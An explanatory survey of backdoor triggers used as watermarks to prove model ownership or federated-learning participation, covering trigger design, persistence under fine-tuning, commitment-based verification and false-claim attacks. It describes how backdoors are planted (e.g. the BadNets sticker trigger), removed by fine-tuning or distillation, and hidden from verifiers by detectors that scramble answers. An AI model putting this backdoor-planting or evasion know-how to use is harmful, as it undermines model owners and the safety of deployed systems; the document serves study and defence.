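# Backdoor triggers as proofs of ownership and participation in machine learning, and whether training erases them

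## What a trigger-based proof is and what it can show

A trigger-based proof is a way to show where a machine-learning model came from, or who helped to train it, using secret inputs for which the model gives outputs that an unrelated model would not. Suppose ten hospitals train one image classifier together. One of them secretly stamps a small red square on some of its own pictures of dogs, relabels them "bird", and trains on them alongside its ordinary data. Later it runs stamped pictures through the joint classifier and counts how many are labelled "bird". An unrelated classifier would label most of them "dog". If the joint classifier labels nearly all of them "bird", then somebody trained it on the stamped pictures, and only that hospital knew about them.

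The red square comes from Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, who designed a check for banks or hospitals that train a model through a server they do not trust. (Telling birds from dogs is an odd job for a hospital, but most experiments in this area use standard collections of everyday photographs.)

The red square is a trigger, meaning a secret input, or a secret pattern added to inputs, for which someone has taught the model a chosen answer. The stamped pictures and their assigned answers make up the trigger set, and the learned link between them is the backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger inputs that get the assigned answer. The name comes from research on attacks, but the measure also applies when there is no attack.

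A trigger can also be a whole image. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) assigned a random class to each of 100 abstract images. They trained classifiers on these images and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers gave the assigned answer for all 100 images, while a classifier trained without the trigger set did so for 7. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a classifier trained without the trigger set matched only 1. This difference is the evidence that a classifier was trained on the trigger set. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs barely changed, at 93.8% with the trigger set and 93.4% without.

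Backdoors began as an attack, which Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, say was first demonstrated in 2017. That year, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model, or downloads a ready-made one, and checks only its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever the sign carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images, so the customer's check would have missed the backdoor. When they retrained a backdoored classifier for US signs on Swedish ones, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. That persistence is a problem for anyone defending a model, but Adi and colleagues (2018) made use of it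 by turning the backdoor into a watermark, a mark that someone embeds in a model to show its origin later.

### Between embedding and testing

A claimant rarely tests the same model in which they planted the trigger. By then, someone has usually trained that model further, averaged it with other models, or both.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on new data. People do it because it takes little computation. Gu and colleagues note that a few hours on a single graphics processor can often adapt an image model to a new task with excellent results. But fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the backdoor. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of a learned behaviour when later training does not include examples of it. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) repeats the usual explanation, that weight updates for new data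 interfere with how the weights encode older knowledge. When someone fine-tunes a copied classifier, the new data contains no red squares, so the model gets no further training on the backdoor.

But a low ASR after fine-tuning does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it only on new people. With some choices of new data, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly returned as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. The network had still stored the old facts when it could not recall them. The experiment tested facts, not triggers, but it is a reason to be cautious about any score measured at a single point in training.

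Federated learning brings averaging into the picture. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google so that many phones could train a shared model without uploading their data. Training goes in rounds. The server sends the current model to the participants, or clients; each client trains it on its own data and returns an update; the server combines the updates into the next model, a step known as aggregation. In federated averaging (FedAvg) the server takes a weighted mean,

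w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where wₖ is the model that client k sends back, nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total over all the clients taking part. With ten hospitals of equal size, each has a weight of one tenth. The change that teaches the classifier about red squares therefore enters the joint model at a tenth of its strength, in the company of nine updates that know nothing of it. A client can compensate by multiplying its trigger signal by a boosting factor before sending it.

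### Three claims

People use triggers to support three different claims, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from running them together.

| Claim | Who makes it | Who judges it | What the opponent wants | The signal must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership: "this model derives from mine" | The model's developer | A trusted third party | To use or sell a copy without detection | Last |
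| Participation: "I or my data took part in its training" | A client or data contributor | The contributor, or a third party in a dispute | To use the joint model without acknowledging the contributor | Last |
| Inclusion: "my update was counted in this round" | A client in that round | The same client | To leave out or alter updates unnoticed | Show at once, then fade |

Ownership is the oldest of these uses and the closest to a court case. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe an accuser who presents evidence to a judge that a suspect's model is stolen. The judge needs no more access to that model than a paying customer has. Adi and colleagues had in mind a company that sells a trained model and later finds a customer reselling it. The customer has an incentive to fine-tune the copy until the trigger stops working, as long as the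 model stays useful. In their experiments, they let this opponent train with as many examples, and for as long, as the original developer had. They also asked "when is it still my model?" Their practical answer was that the claim stands while the model remains accurate on both the original task and the trigger set, and they left the theoretical answer to later work. The question matters because a model can in principle change so much that a surviving trigger is all it has in common with the original.

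Proof of participation applies to models that several parties trained together. *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lets every client in a federation embed its own secret mark and check it later without the others' help. If an outsider copies the joint model, any client can test the copy for its own trigger. In some arrangements, a trigger is the only mark a client can embed. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies a set-up in which clients hold only the first layers of the network, while the server holds the rest and controls the training objective. A client there cannot write a signature into the server's weights, but it controls its own data, so it can add examples stamped with its trigger.

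The party disputing a participation claim may be whoever runs the server that combines the clients' updates. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) simulated 30 clients fine-tuning a language model, two of which used text with a hidden statistical watermark. When the server simply averaged the updates, the watermark left a clear trace in a model of 410 million parameters. A model that had never trained on the watermarked text would have had about a 2 in 100 million chance of scoring that high. When the server discarded updates that looked unlike the rest, the corresponding probability rose to 0.61, which is no evidence of training on that text. This watermark is a bias in word choice, not a trigger, so the numbers do not carry over to triggers such as red squares. The conflict of interest still applies, because the contributor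 needs a signal that lasts at least until the end of training, and the server's operator may prefer that it doesn't.

A trigger can also support a much smaller claim, that a server included a client's update in the combined model. Qin and colleagues consider a server that the hospitals have hired to combine their updates. It does not own the model, and it might skip some updates to save computing costs or to favour one institution over a rival. In each round, one client, whose identity the server does not know, adds a trigger signal to its update and tests the combined model as soon as it arrives. A high ASR means the server used the update, and a low one means it omitted or altered it. Secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the combined update, helps hide the testing client.

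A lasting signal would do harm in this scheme. The clients take turns as tester, and each makes its trigger set once and reuses it every turn. With ten hospitals, the one that tests in round 3 tests again in round 13 with the same red square. If the backdoor from round 3 still worked, the server could discard that hospital's update in round 13 and still pass the test. Old triggers would also pile up in the model and degrade its ordinary performance. Qin and colleagues therefore rely on catastrophic forgetting to clear each signal, and they end the procedure by fine-tuning on clean data.

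A thief would apply that same last step to a model carrying an ownership mark. An ASR that falls to chance after fine-tuning is a failure for Adi and colleagues but a success for Qin and colleagues. Part of the difference in durability probably comes from how they embed the trigger. Adi and colleagues got their most durable marks by mixing trigger images into every batch from the start of training, whereas Qin and colleagues injected the signal only once, in a boosted update.

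### Two senses of "private"

The word "private" appears often in this literature and has two meanings. The simpler one is that the triggers are secret. The hospital keeps the red square secret because anyone who knows it can train the model to ignore it, or can pass the test while pretending to be the hospital.

The other meaning concerns who can run the test. Adi and colleagues call their basic scheme "privately verifiable" because the judge needs the secret trigger inputs and their assigned answers to check the model. If the judge leaks them, whoever holds the model can remove the mark by retraining it on those inputs. The owner can therefore convince only a third party that is honest and keeps the secret. Adi and colleagues think this is acceptable for intellectual-property disputes, where a trusted judge exists. They also suggest embedding several backdoors and using one per dispute,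 though a model can hold only a limited number. Another option they sketch is a cryptographic proof that convinces the public without revealing the triggers.

An inclusion test is even more private. The client that planted the trigger also judges the result and tells the others whether to accept the round. The other nine hospitals must rely on its report. The security analysis by Qin and colleagues deals with a dishonest server. A hospital that reported false failures to discredit an honest server would be a separate problem.

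### What a positive test supports

If the trigger set is sound, a high ASR supports only the conclusion that someone trained this model, or an ancestor of it, on these pairs of inputs and answers. "Ancestor" is meant broadly here, because Liu and colleagues count as stolen both a direct copy and a surrogate that a thief trains on answers obtained by querying the original from outside.

The condition about the trigger set matters because a dishonest accuser can otherwise win a claim against someone who stole nothing. Liu and colleagues showed this with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a model err and often cause the same error in models that other people trained separately. The accuser prepares such inputs on their own model and registers them with a timestamp before the victim's model exists. These false claims succeeded against independently trained classifiers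 that had never been trained on the accuser's pairs, including the one behind Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a similar fraud against schemes that identify a model by inputs derived from it after training. A judge therefore has to ask how the claimant obtained the trigger inputs, because an early date and a high score do not settle that.

A trigger-based proof does not settle who legally owns a model. Li, Wang and Liew (2021), in *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat proof of ownership, federated learning and the transfer of intellectual property as three scenarios, each with its own protocol. Transfer needs its own protocol because a company's trigger stays in the weights when it sells a model outright, so the company could still pass an ownership test after giving up every right to the model. An engineer who secretly added a personal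 trigger set during training could also pass one. Whether any of the ten hospitals may sell the classifier depends on what they agreed among themselves.

The ASR also doesn't measure how much anyone contributed. On CIFAR-10, a hundred abstract images alongside 50,000 ordinary training photographs were enough for a perfect score, though they taught the classifier nothing useful. A working trigger confirms that the model learned from the stamped examples. Tang and colleagues go too far when they take it as confirmation that the client's private data, and thus its contribution, is in the model. The same problem affects the use of marks against free-riders, clients that join a federation to obtain the model and do no work for it. The free-riders that Li, Fan and colleagues describe send back recycled weights or random noise, and they have no mark to show because they never trained on anything.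 But a free-rider willing to do a little work could train on only stamped dog images, boost the resulting update, and pass the same test as a hospital that had supplied half the useful data.

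## Choosing triggers and labels

The hospital's red square and Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures are different solutions to the same design problem. An unmarked model should rarely give the assigned answer to a trigger, and the claimant must be able to make the trigger with the data and access they have. It also helps if a thief who runs a copied model can't tell the trigger from an ordinary query. No known type of trigger fully meets all three criteria.

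Loss of ordinary accuracy rarely decides which trigger to choose. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) embedded 11 published schemes in models for five image collections. Test accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points when the triggers were unrelated pictures, noise, stamped text or adversarial examples.

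### Families of image trigger

Unrelated pictures, such as abstract images, are the simplest triggers to make. They require control over training but no gradients and no photographs from the task. If the claimant draws pictures and labels at random, as Adi and colleagues did, someone who obtains some of them learns nothing about the others. Unrelated pictures also tend to survive fine-tuning better than most triggers. But the model has to memorise each one separately, and the claimant has only as many test queries as pictures in the set.

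The claimant makes a noise trigger by adding random speckle to real images or by using an image of pure noise. Noise has no correct label, so training the model to label it "bird" conflicts less with the ordinary task than mislabelling a dog does. But speckled images are easy to spot, and it is hard to train a model to give different labels to noise images that look similar.

When the trigger is a patch or text laid over real images, the claimant can make new queries by stamping more photographs. The photographs must come from the task, however, and a server that coordinates federated learning often has none. The stamp also has to be subtle enough. Guo and Potkonjak (2019), in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, warn that a very prominent pattern can trigger networks that never trained on it, which would make it useless as evidence.

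Adversarially perturbed images need the most access, because the claimant computes them from the gradients of a model that is already trained. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, change every pixel of an image x by a small step ε in the direction that increases the model's error:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss, θ the model's weights and y the correct label. Half of their trigger set consists of altered images that the model misclassifies, and half of altered images that it still classifies correctly. They then fine-tune the model until it labels all of them correctly. Including images that the model already classified correctly keeps its decision boundaries from moving too far.

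This scheme is harmless because it never teaches the model a wrong answer, but the evidence is weaker because an unmarked model may well give correct answers too. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that it does so half the time, which gives a null rate (the ASR of a model that never trained on the trigger set) of 1/2, compared with about 1/10 for random labels in a ten-class task. In their tests on handwritten digits, some unmarked networks passed when ε was 0.025 or 0.1, and none did at 0.5. Adi and colleagues object that the method depends on adversarial examples transferring between models, and that it is unclear when they do.

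*WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) describes triggers for claimants who have no training data. Each trigger is an image of pure noise with a pattern drawn on it, and each class has a pattern of a different colour, shape, orientation and position. The claimant needs to know only the input size and the list of classes. The patterns are easy for a model to learn. When a federated server retrained the joint model on them after each round, the retraining took about 3% as much work as the clients' own training, compared with 10% on handwritten digits and 6% on CIFAR-10 when the triggers were unrelated pictures.

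At the opposite extreme, *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (2019) uses ordinary training images with changed labels, such as one particular dog photograph labelled "cat", so the images themselves don't look unusual. But these marks mostly vanished when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models, presumably because training on ordinary, correctly labelled images counteracts them. Image generators involve a similar trade-off. According to *Cert-LAS* (2026), artificial triggers such as rare words survive fine-tuning better than familiar concepts but are harder to keep secret because they look odd.

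### Labels and set size

Giving every picture in a trigger set the same label makes the set easier for a model to learn, but also easy to forge. If every label is "bird", an unmarked classifier that happens to label anything unfamiliar as a bird would match the whole set, so a hundred matches might be little better evidence than one. With random labels spread over ten classes, the same classifier would match only about ten pictures in a hundred.

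The patterns in WAFFLE are a compromise, because they use ten labels but give every image with the same pattern the same label. Tekgul and colleagues calculate that 47 matches out of 100 would put the chance of a false claim below 1 in 2⁶⁴, which treats the images as 100 independent trials. If an unmarked model gave the same answer to all ten images that share a pattern, there would be only ten trials. Matching five patterns by luck would then be enough to pass, and the chance of that is about 1 in 600. The noise behind the patterns varies, so the images probably amount to somewhere between ten and 100 independent trials.

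More items strengthen a claim when their labels are independent, but a model can memorise only so many before its performance on its main task suffers. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-way trade-off between how long a mark lasts, how much information it holds and how little it harms the model. In tests by Le Merrer and colleagues, one small digit classifier lost 0.4% of its accuracy with 20 trigger images and 0.8% with 100, while a recurrent network lost almost none with either number. A hundred items has become a common choice. This limit is harder to stay within when several participants each want their own set, because the total grows in proportion to the number of participants.

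### A trigger set made from a key

In *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2022) generate a trigger set from a short secret key. Their method is meant for a company that starts a federation and joins it as a client. Encryption hides the model from the server, so the company has to embed the watermark as a client.

By default, the company divides the 32 by 32 pixel image area into a 4 by 4 grid of patches, each 8 by 8 pixels. For a ten-class task, the key is an ordered list of ten patches and an ordering of the ten labels. The company generates a small square of random noise, places it in the first patch on the list, leaves the rest of the image black, and assigns the first label. Then it copies the same square into the second patch as well and assigns the second label, and so on up to ten patches.

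If the list of patches begins with 5, 12 and 3, and the list of classes begins with "bird", "truck" and "dog", then an image with noise in patch 5 alone is labelled "bird". An image with noise in patches 5 and 12 is labelled "truck", and one with noise in all three is labelled "dog". Each noise square yields ten images, one for each class, so ten squares make a set of 100.

The model learns the location of the noise rather than its appearance, so the company can keep producing new queries from one key. Yang and colleagues trained on 100 images with this noise and tested on 1,000 made with the same key. The attack success rate was at least 98.9% in all twelve of their marked models and at most 11% in unmarked ones.

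The number of possible keys is the number of ordered choices of ten patches from sixteen, times the number of orderings of ten labels:

16!/6! × 10! ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁷

Yang and colleagues say that trying every key would take about 3,170 years, but their assumptions of 0.01 seconds per image and 1,000 images per key imply about 33 billion years.

Smaller patches give many more keys, so Yang and colleagues compared three patch sizes. They ran the trigger images through an input filter that resizes, smooths and distorts them, as a thief might do with every query. The last four columns give the ASR after filtering, for a small network (LeNet) and a larger one (VGG), on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10.

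| Patch size | Patches | Possible keys | LeNet, MNIST | VGG, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 1.05 × 10¹⁷ | 84.8% | 98.9% | 62.1% | 77.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 36 | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 94.7% | 80.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| 2 × 2 | 256 | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 67.6% | 54.4% | 41.3% | 52.9% |

The smallest patches, at 2 × 2 pixels, did worst in every column. Smoothing easily removes them, and fine-tuning greatly reduced their ASR, while models with larger patches kept a high ASR. Yang and colleagues think that a network can learn such tiny patches only by overfitting, and they recommend either of the larger sizes. Neither of those two did consistently better than the other, and both allow more keys than anyone could search.

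The extra keys add little protection anyway, because a large key space does not stop a rival from making a different trigger set that also passes. The number of keys affects how hard it is to find the company's key, but a rival with a copy of the model doesn't need that key. They can feed the model any pictures, record its answers, and present the list as their trigger set. Lee and colleagues more deliberately used gradient descent to adjust ordinary images until a copied model gave the answers they wanted. For nine of the 11 schemes, the forged images scored at least 94% on all five image collections without any retraining of the copied model.

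What separates the company from the rival is that the company chose its set before anyone could copy the model. It can prove this only if it registered the set at the time. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) has the owner generate the triggers and random labels from a secret key, then publish a timestamped hash of that key before releasing the model. (The hash is a commitment, a cryptographic seal that hides the key but prevents its owner from changing it later.)

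An early date doesn't protect against a claimant who registers inputs that fool many models. Liu and colleagues describe this fraud for classifiers, and *SWAP* (2025) describes it for learned prompts. Preventing claimants from choosing their own secrets is safer. In *OVLA*, Fu and Li (2023) propose that a trusted authority run each user's chosen text through a registration function and issue the resulting key.

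### Odd-looking queries and unsafe triggers

A thief who can't remove a backdoor can try to stop the claimant from triggering it. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (Hitaj and Mancini, 2018) describes a small detector trained to tell abstract pictures from ordinary photographs, using image features taken from the stolen network itself. Its accuracy was 93% to 96%, depending on the network. The thief's service could refuse suspicious queries, but a refusal might alert the claimant, so the paper proposes returning a random label instead. In a ten-class task, about one in ten flagged triggers would then get the label the claimant expects, roughly the same as with an unmarked model, even though the backdoor still works.

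They had included abstract pictures in their detector's training data. Lee and colleagues gave the thief only ordinary images and trained one autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) for each class. The model assigns an image to a class, and if the autoencoder for that class rebuilds the image badly, the thief treats the image as a trigger. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

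| Trigger | Detection on MNIST | On CIFAR-10 | On CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | 99.5% | 67.5% | 81.0% |
| Other unrelated pictures | 98.3% | 49.7% | 86.7% |
| Noise | 98.4% | 99.6% | 90.3% |
| Stamped text | 98.3% | 98.6% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 99.5% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary images, changed labels | 62.5% | 78.0% | 82.0% |

Almost any trigger image is easy to detect among handwritten digits, but unrelated pictures are fairly hard to detect among varied photographs. Even ordinary images with changed labels are sometimes detected, probably because an autoencoder trained on cats reconstructs dogs poorly.

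A detector's accuracy depends on the thief's data. When Tekgul and colleagues gave a single thief a balanced sample of CIFAR-10, the detector caught 64% of the WAFFLE patterns and wrongly flagged 0.8% of ordinary images. With the unbalanced data that real clients often hold, it caught 89.5% but also flagged 53% of ordinary images, so a service that scrambled its answers to flagged images would be useless.

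Triggers that work on natural images are also a safety hazard. The hospital's red square makes the model label any dog a "bird", no matter who adds the square. In a driving system, the equivalent would be Gu and colleagues' sticky note, and Hitaj and Mancini imagine a trigger that makes a car read a speed sign as 90 miles per hour. Keeping the trigger secret is weak protection, since someone may find the pattern by studying the model or produce something similar by accident. A set of abstract pictures is much safer because the wrong answers are for images that the system should never receive in use.

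Fu and Li still use a stamp as the trigger, but they train the network to ignore it until someone adds a secret set of changes to the network's weights. Only the altered network gives the assigned answer, so the trigger makes the released model no more dangerous than an unmarked one. The drawback is that the judge needs the suspect's weights to make these changes, and a thief who sells only answers to queries will not hand them over willingly.

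## Registering a trigger set and settling a claim

A trigger set is good evidence only if the claimant chose it before anyone else could copy the model. Depositing the set with someone in advance would show this, but that person could use it to train the backdoor away. Adi and colleagues avoid this by using commitments, which hide the set from everyone else and prevent the owner from changing it.

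### KeyGen, Mark and Verify

KeyGen, one of the scheme's three algorithms, picks n trigger images at random and a wrong label for each. It then makes a separate cryptographic commitment to each image and each label, mixing a fresh random string into each commitment. Because there are so few possible labels, without these strings anyone could uncover a label in a ten-class task by computing commitments to all ten labels and checking which one matched. The owner publishes the 2n commitments as the verification key and keeps the images, labels and random strings secret as the marking key.

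The Mark step embeds the backdoor, either by training a new model on the trigger set and the ordinary data together or by continuing to train one that is already trained.

Verify needs both keys and access to the suspect model. The judge goes through three steps and rejects the claim if any of them fails:

1. Check that each label really is wrong for its image.
2. Open every commitment with its random string and check that the contents match.
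3. Run the images through the suspect model and check that it gives the assigned label for all but a small fraction ε of them.

Step 1 stops a claimant from registering a hundred dog photographs labelled "dog", which any good classifier would label the same way. Abstract pictures have no correct label, so they pass this step with any label. In the theory, ε is also the error rate the model is allowed on ordinary inputs. A threshold for practical use needs more careful statistics.

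### What the scheme should guarantee

Adi and colleagues require that marking leave the model about as accurate as before. They define most of the other guarantees as games that a cheater with limited computing time should almost never win.

Correctness, the simplest guarantee, requires that a model the owner marked honestly pass verification with the owner's key. Otherwise, the owner might fail to prove ownership of even an unaltered stolen copy.

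Non-trivial ownership requires that a cheat cannot claim a model using a key pair prepared without seeing it. The cheat knows the algorithm and prepares the key pair in advance. Someone else then trains and marks a model, and the cheat wins if the prepared key passes on it.

A mark is unremovable if a thief cannot produce a model that is about as accurate as the marked one but fails the owner's test. The thief is given the marked model, the published commitments and the correct label for any input they ask about.

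Unforgeability means that a thief who has the marked model and the owner's commitments cannot impersonate the owner by producing a secret key that opens those commitments and passes the test. This protects only the owner's registration. A thief might instead embed and register a new trigger set, which Adi and colleagues call ownership piracy and leave out of their theorem.

### The premise behind the theorem

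According to the theorem, the three algorithms provide all these guarantees if a secure commitment scheme and a strong backdoor both exist. A backdoor is strong if two randomly drawn trigger sets almost never overlap and someone who doesn't know the trigger set cannot remove the backdoor faster than they could train a good model. More exactly, any method they use to remove it while keeping the model accurate must also be able to turn an arbitrary model, even a useless one, into an accurate one in the same time.

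With that assumption, the proof of unremovability is short. The thief can see the published commitments, which the definition of a strong backdoor leaves out. The proof replaces these one at a time with commitments to an unrelated trigger set. Because sealed values all look alike, the thief's chance of success stays practically the same. A thief who succeeds could therefore have removed a strong backdoor without the commitments, in less time than it takes to train a good model, which contradicts the assumption.

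The proof shows that publishing the commitments is safe, but it assumes that the backdoor is strong, meaning that it persists. For a real network, only experiments can support that assumption, such as the fine-tuning tests that Adi and colleagues ran. Yang and colleagues, to prove that their own federated watermark is robust, cite Adi and colleagues as having demonstrated that a backdoor is strong when its trigger images appear in every training batch. What they call a proof therefore rests on an assumption about neural networks. Ngo and colleagues, who evaluated how long such marks last, observe that most schemes claim robustness with little theory behind it. They mention one exception, a certified watermark based on randomized smoothing, a technique that averages results over random noise.

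In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) report removing the mark by training a fresh model on the marked model's answers to their queries. They report needing no knowledge of the trigger set and no correctly labelled data. The attack took about as long as training a network, so it doesn't strictly break a definition that limits only the thief's time. But time may be the wrong thing to limit, because collecting and labelling data is often the expensive part of building a model, and this attack skips it. Adi and colleagues mention restricting access to correct labels as an alternative definition, but they didn't adopt it.

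Shafieinejad and colleagues also describe a faster attack for a thief who has the weights. The thief pushes the stolen model's weights towards zero to weaken the backdoor, then fine-tunes the model to recover the lost accuracy. If this takes much less time than training a model, it contradicts the premise for the marks they tested.

### Dates and rival claims

A commitment doesn't show when it was made, so a thief could forge a trigger set from a stolen copy of the model and then commit to it. Adi and colleagues therefore require the owner to publish the verification key before using it, for example on a blockchain or another time-stamped bulletin board.

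The owner needs to register a trigger set before letting anyone else have the model, not just before a dispute begins. Otherwise, a thief could copy the model in March and register their own trigger set in April, before the owner registers in May. When they go to a judge in June, the thief would have the earlier date.

Liu and colleagues include the date in their general definition of an ownership claim. The claimant seals their name, their model, the trigger inputs and the labels in one commitment and has it time-stamped. The judge then checks that the claimant's model and the suspect model both pass the trigger test, and that the commitment is valid and older than any the suspect has made. Most of the published schemes they surveyed don't mention time-stamping, and some don't mention commitments at all.

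This rule also settles most cases in which both parties pass. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) lists three ways to forge a watermark: recover the owner's mark and claim it, add a new mark, or find inputs that happen to behave like a mark. All three require access to the finished model, so if the owner registered before release, the forger's registration date is later and the owner wins.

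Without dates, the two parties reach a stalemate, and the judge needs other evidence. One argument, which Lee and colleagues trace to image and video watermarking, is that the thief cannot produce a copy that lacks the owner's mark. Adi and colleagues suggest a different test. They embedded a second set of 100 pictures in a model that already had one set, training for as many passes over the data as they had for the first. When they fine-tuned the model, the original set still worked, but the ASR of the new set dropped sharply. A judge could in principle fine-tune a disputed copy and see which mark weakens.

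Lee and colleagues point out that a sensible thief would remove the owner's mark before adding a new one. The thief can then show a copy without the owner's mark, and no older mark remains to outlast the new one. Time-stamps can decide between two working marks, but an early date doesn't help the owner here, because a claim needs a trigger set that still works on the suspect model.

### False claims with an early date

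A time-stamp also fails to stop false claims based on adversarial examples, which the theorem was meant to exclude. The proof of non-trivial ownership assumes that an unmarked model rarely errs on ordinary images and answers at random on meaningless ones. But a low error rate is an average over randomly drawn images, so it doesn't rule out errors on images that a cheat has deliberately chosen.

Liu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in two, trained their own model on one half, and used ten more models to find 100 altered images that fooled all of them. They then tested these images on a suspect model with a different architecture, which they had trained on the other half. It gave the accuser's label for 94.3% of the images. That is above all three thresholds they considered for Adi and colleagues' scheme: 10%, the highest score among unrelated models; 48%, the lowest score among models extracted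 from the source model; and 29%, a compromise between the two.

| Suspect model | Score of the false trigger set | Range of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 10–48% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 72.6% | 15–32% |
| Amazon Rekognition (faces) | 68.4% | 25.7–59% |

The strict rule in Verify would not have stopped the CIFAR-10 claim either. It allows a model to miss triggers at the same rate as ordinary images, and this suspect model missed 13.7% of ordinary images but only 5.7% of the false triggers. The attack also took little compute, with about 14 minutes on one graphics processor to compute the images and 18 minutes to train each of the ten extra models.

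Liu and colleagues discuss several countermeasures. Requiring a cryptographic proof that the claimant followed the rules doesn't work for watermarks, because the claimant picks the images before the proof begins. A developer can partly protect a model by training it on adversarial examples. In their test, this cut the false score from 94.3% to 32.5%, which was still above the compromise threshold. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

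The judge can check a claim more reliably by training a few unrelated models and running the claimant's trigger set on them. If they all look stolen too, the trigger set doesn't prove ownership. A cheat might file repeated claims to learn about the judge's models, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them. The safest option is for the judge to choose the trigger set and give it to the owner before training. This stops a cheat from picking the images, but every owner then has to deal with the judge for every model they release, even though most models will never be disputed.

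### Tests that use up the triggers

Verify reveals the whole marking key to whoever runs it, so if the key leaks after an owner convinces one judge, the owner may be unable to convince the next. A trusted judge will keep the key secret, but a judge without the suspect's weights still has to send the trigger images to the suspect's service. Liu and colleagues note that the suspect need not know a test is under way, but the service's logs will contain the images, and a detector might find them there.

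The owner can also reveal only part of the trigger set at a time. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, the owner sends a subset to an arbiter, who queries the suspect model and compares its score with a threshold. The owner keeps the rest secret for later disputes. Revealing triggers in parts works well with Adi and colleagues' triggers, which are drawn independently.

Showing the arbiter only a subset of the triggers works poorly for Yang and colleagues' scheme, because all their triggers come from one secret ordering of patches and labels. The number of filled patches in an image shows its place in that order, so ten images, one for each class, are enough to reconstruct the whole key. An arbiter who did so could make unlimited images for training the backdoor away. The subset therefore protects the owner only if the arbiter is honest, which Yang and colleagues assume anyway.

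### Zero-knowledge verification

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A claimant could use one to prove that they know inputs and labels that match the published commitments, and that the model gives those labels. They could prove this to any number of people and keep the trigger set secret.

Step 1 makes it hard to turn Verify into such a proof, because no formula can decide whether a label is wrong for a picture, so a person has to look. In an appendix, Adi and colleagues solve this by having the owner give up the secrecy of part of the trigger set. To end up with at least 100 sound triggers, the owner commits to 400 pictures and their labels, then feeds all the commitments into a hash function, which returns 400 random-looking bits. The owner opens the pictures whose bit is 1, about 200 of them, and anyone can check that their labels are wrong. The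 owner can't choose which ones to open, because the bits depend on the commitments.

The other 200 or so stay sealed, and only these go into the model. An owner who includes one correctly labelled picture has a 50% chance of being caught, and the chance of hiding more than 100 is negligible, so at least about half of the sealed pictures must be wrongly labelled, as required. A zero-knowledge proof then covers steps 2 and 3 for the sealed pictures. The check doesn't catch adversarial examples, because their labels really are wrong.

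Adi and colleagues left an efficient version of the proof as an open problem. Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues built what they describe as the first complete system, *ZKROWNN* (2023). Their mark is in the network's internal activations instead of its final answers. The claimant proves that running secret inputs through the network up to a secret layer produces activations that decode to a secret bit string with few enough errors. For image models, the proof took as little as 11 seconds to generate and a millisecond to check. It is 128 bytes long, and the claimant generates it only once, for all verifiers.

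These figures depend on a trusted party generating the keys for the proof system, and doing so again whenever the computation changes. The full examples were small networks with the mark in the first hidden layer, and a deeper mark takes more computation to prove. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the proof as revealing nothing about the trigger or the model. The proof does hide the trigger, but the suspect model is a public input, so the people checking the proof need its weights.

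A more serious gap is that Sheybani and colleagues assume the claimant follows the protocol. Their public inputs are the suspect model and the permitted error rate, and don't include a dated commitment. A dishonest claimant could therefore take any model, pick some inputs, see which bits they decode to, and prove knowledge of a "watermark" that nobody embedded. The design in Adi and colleagues' appendix avoids this by also making the claimant prove that the inputs match commitments already on the public record.

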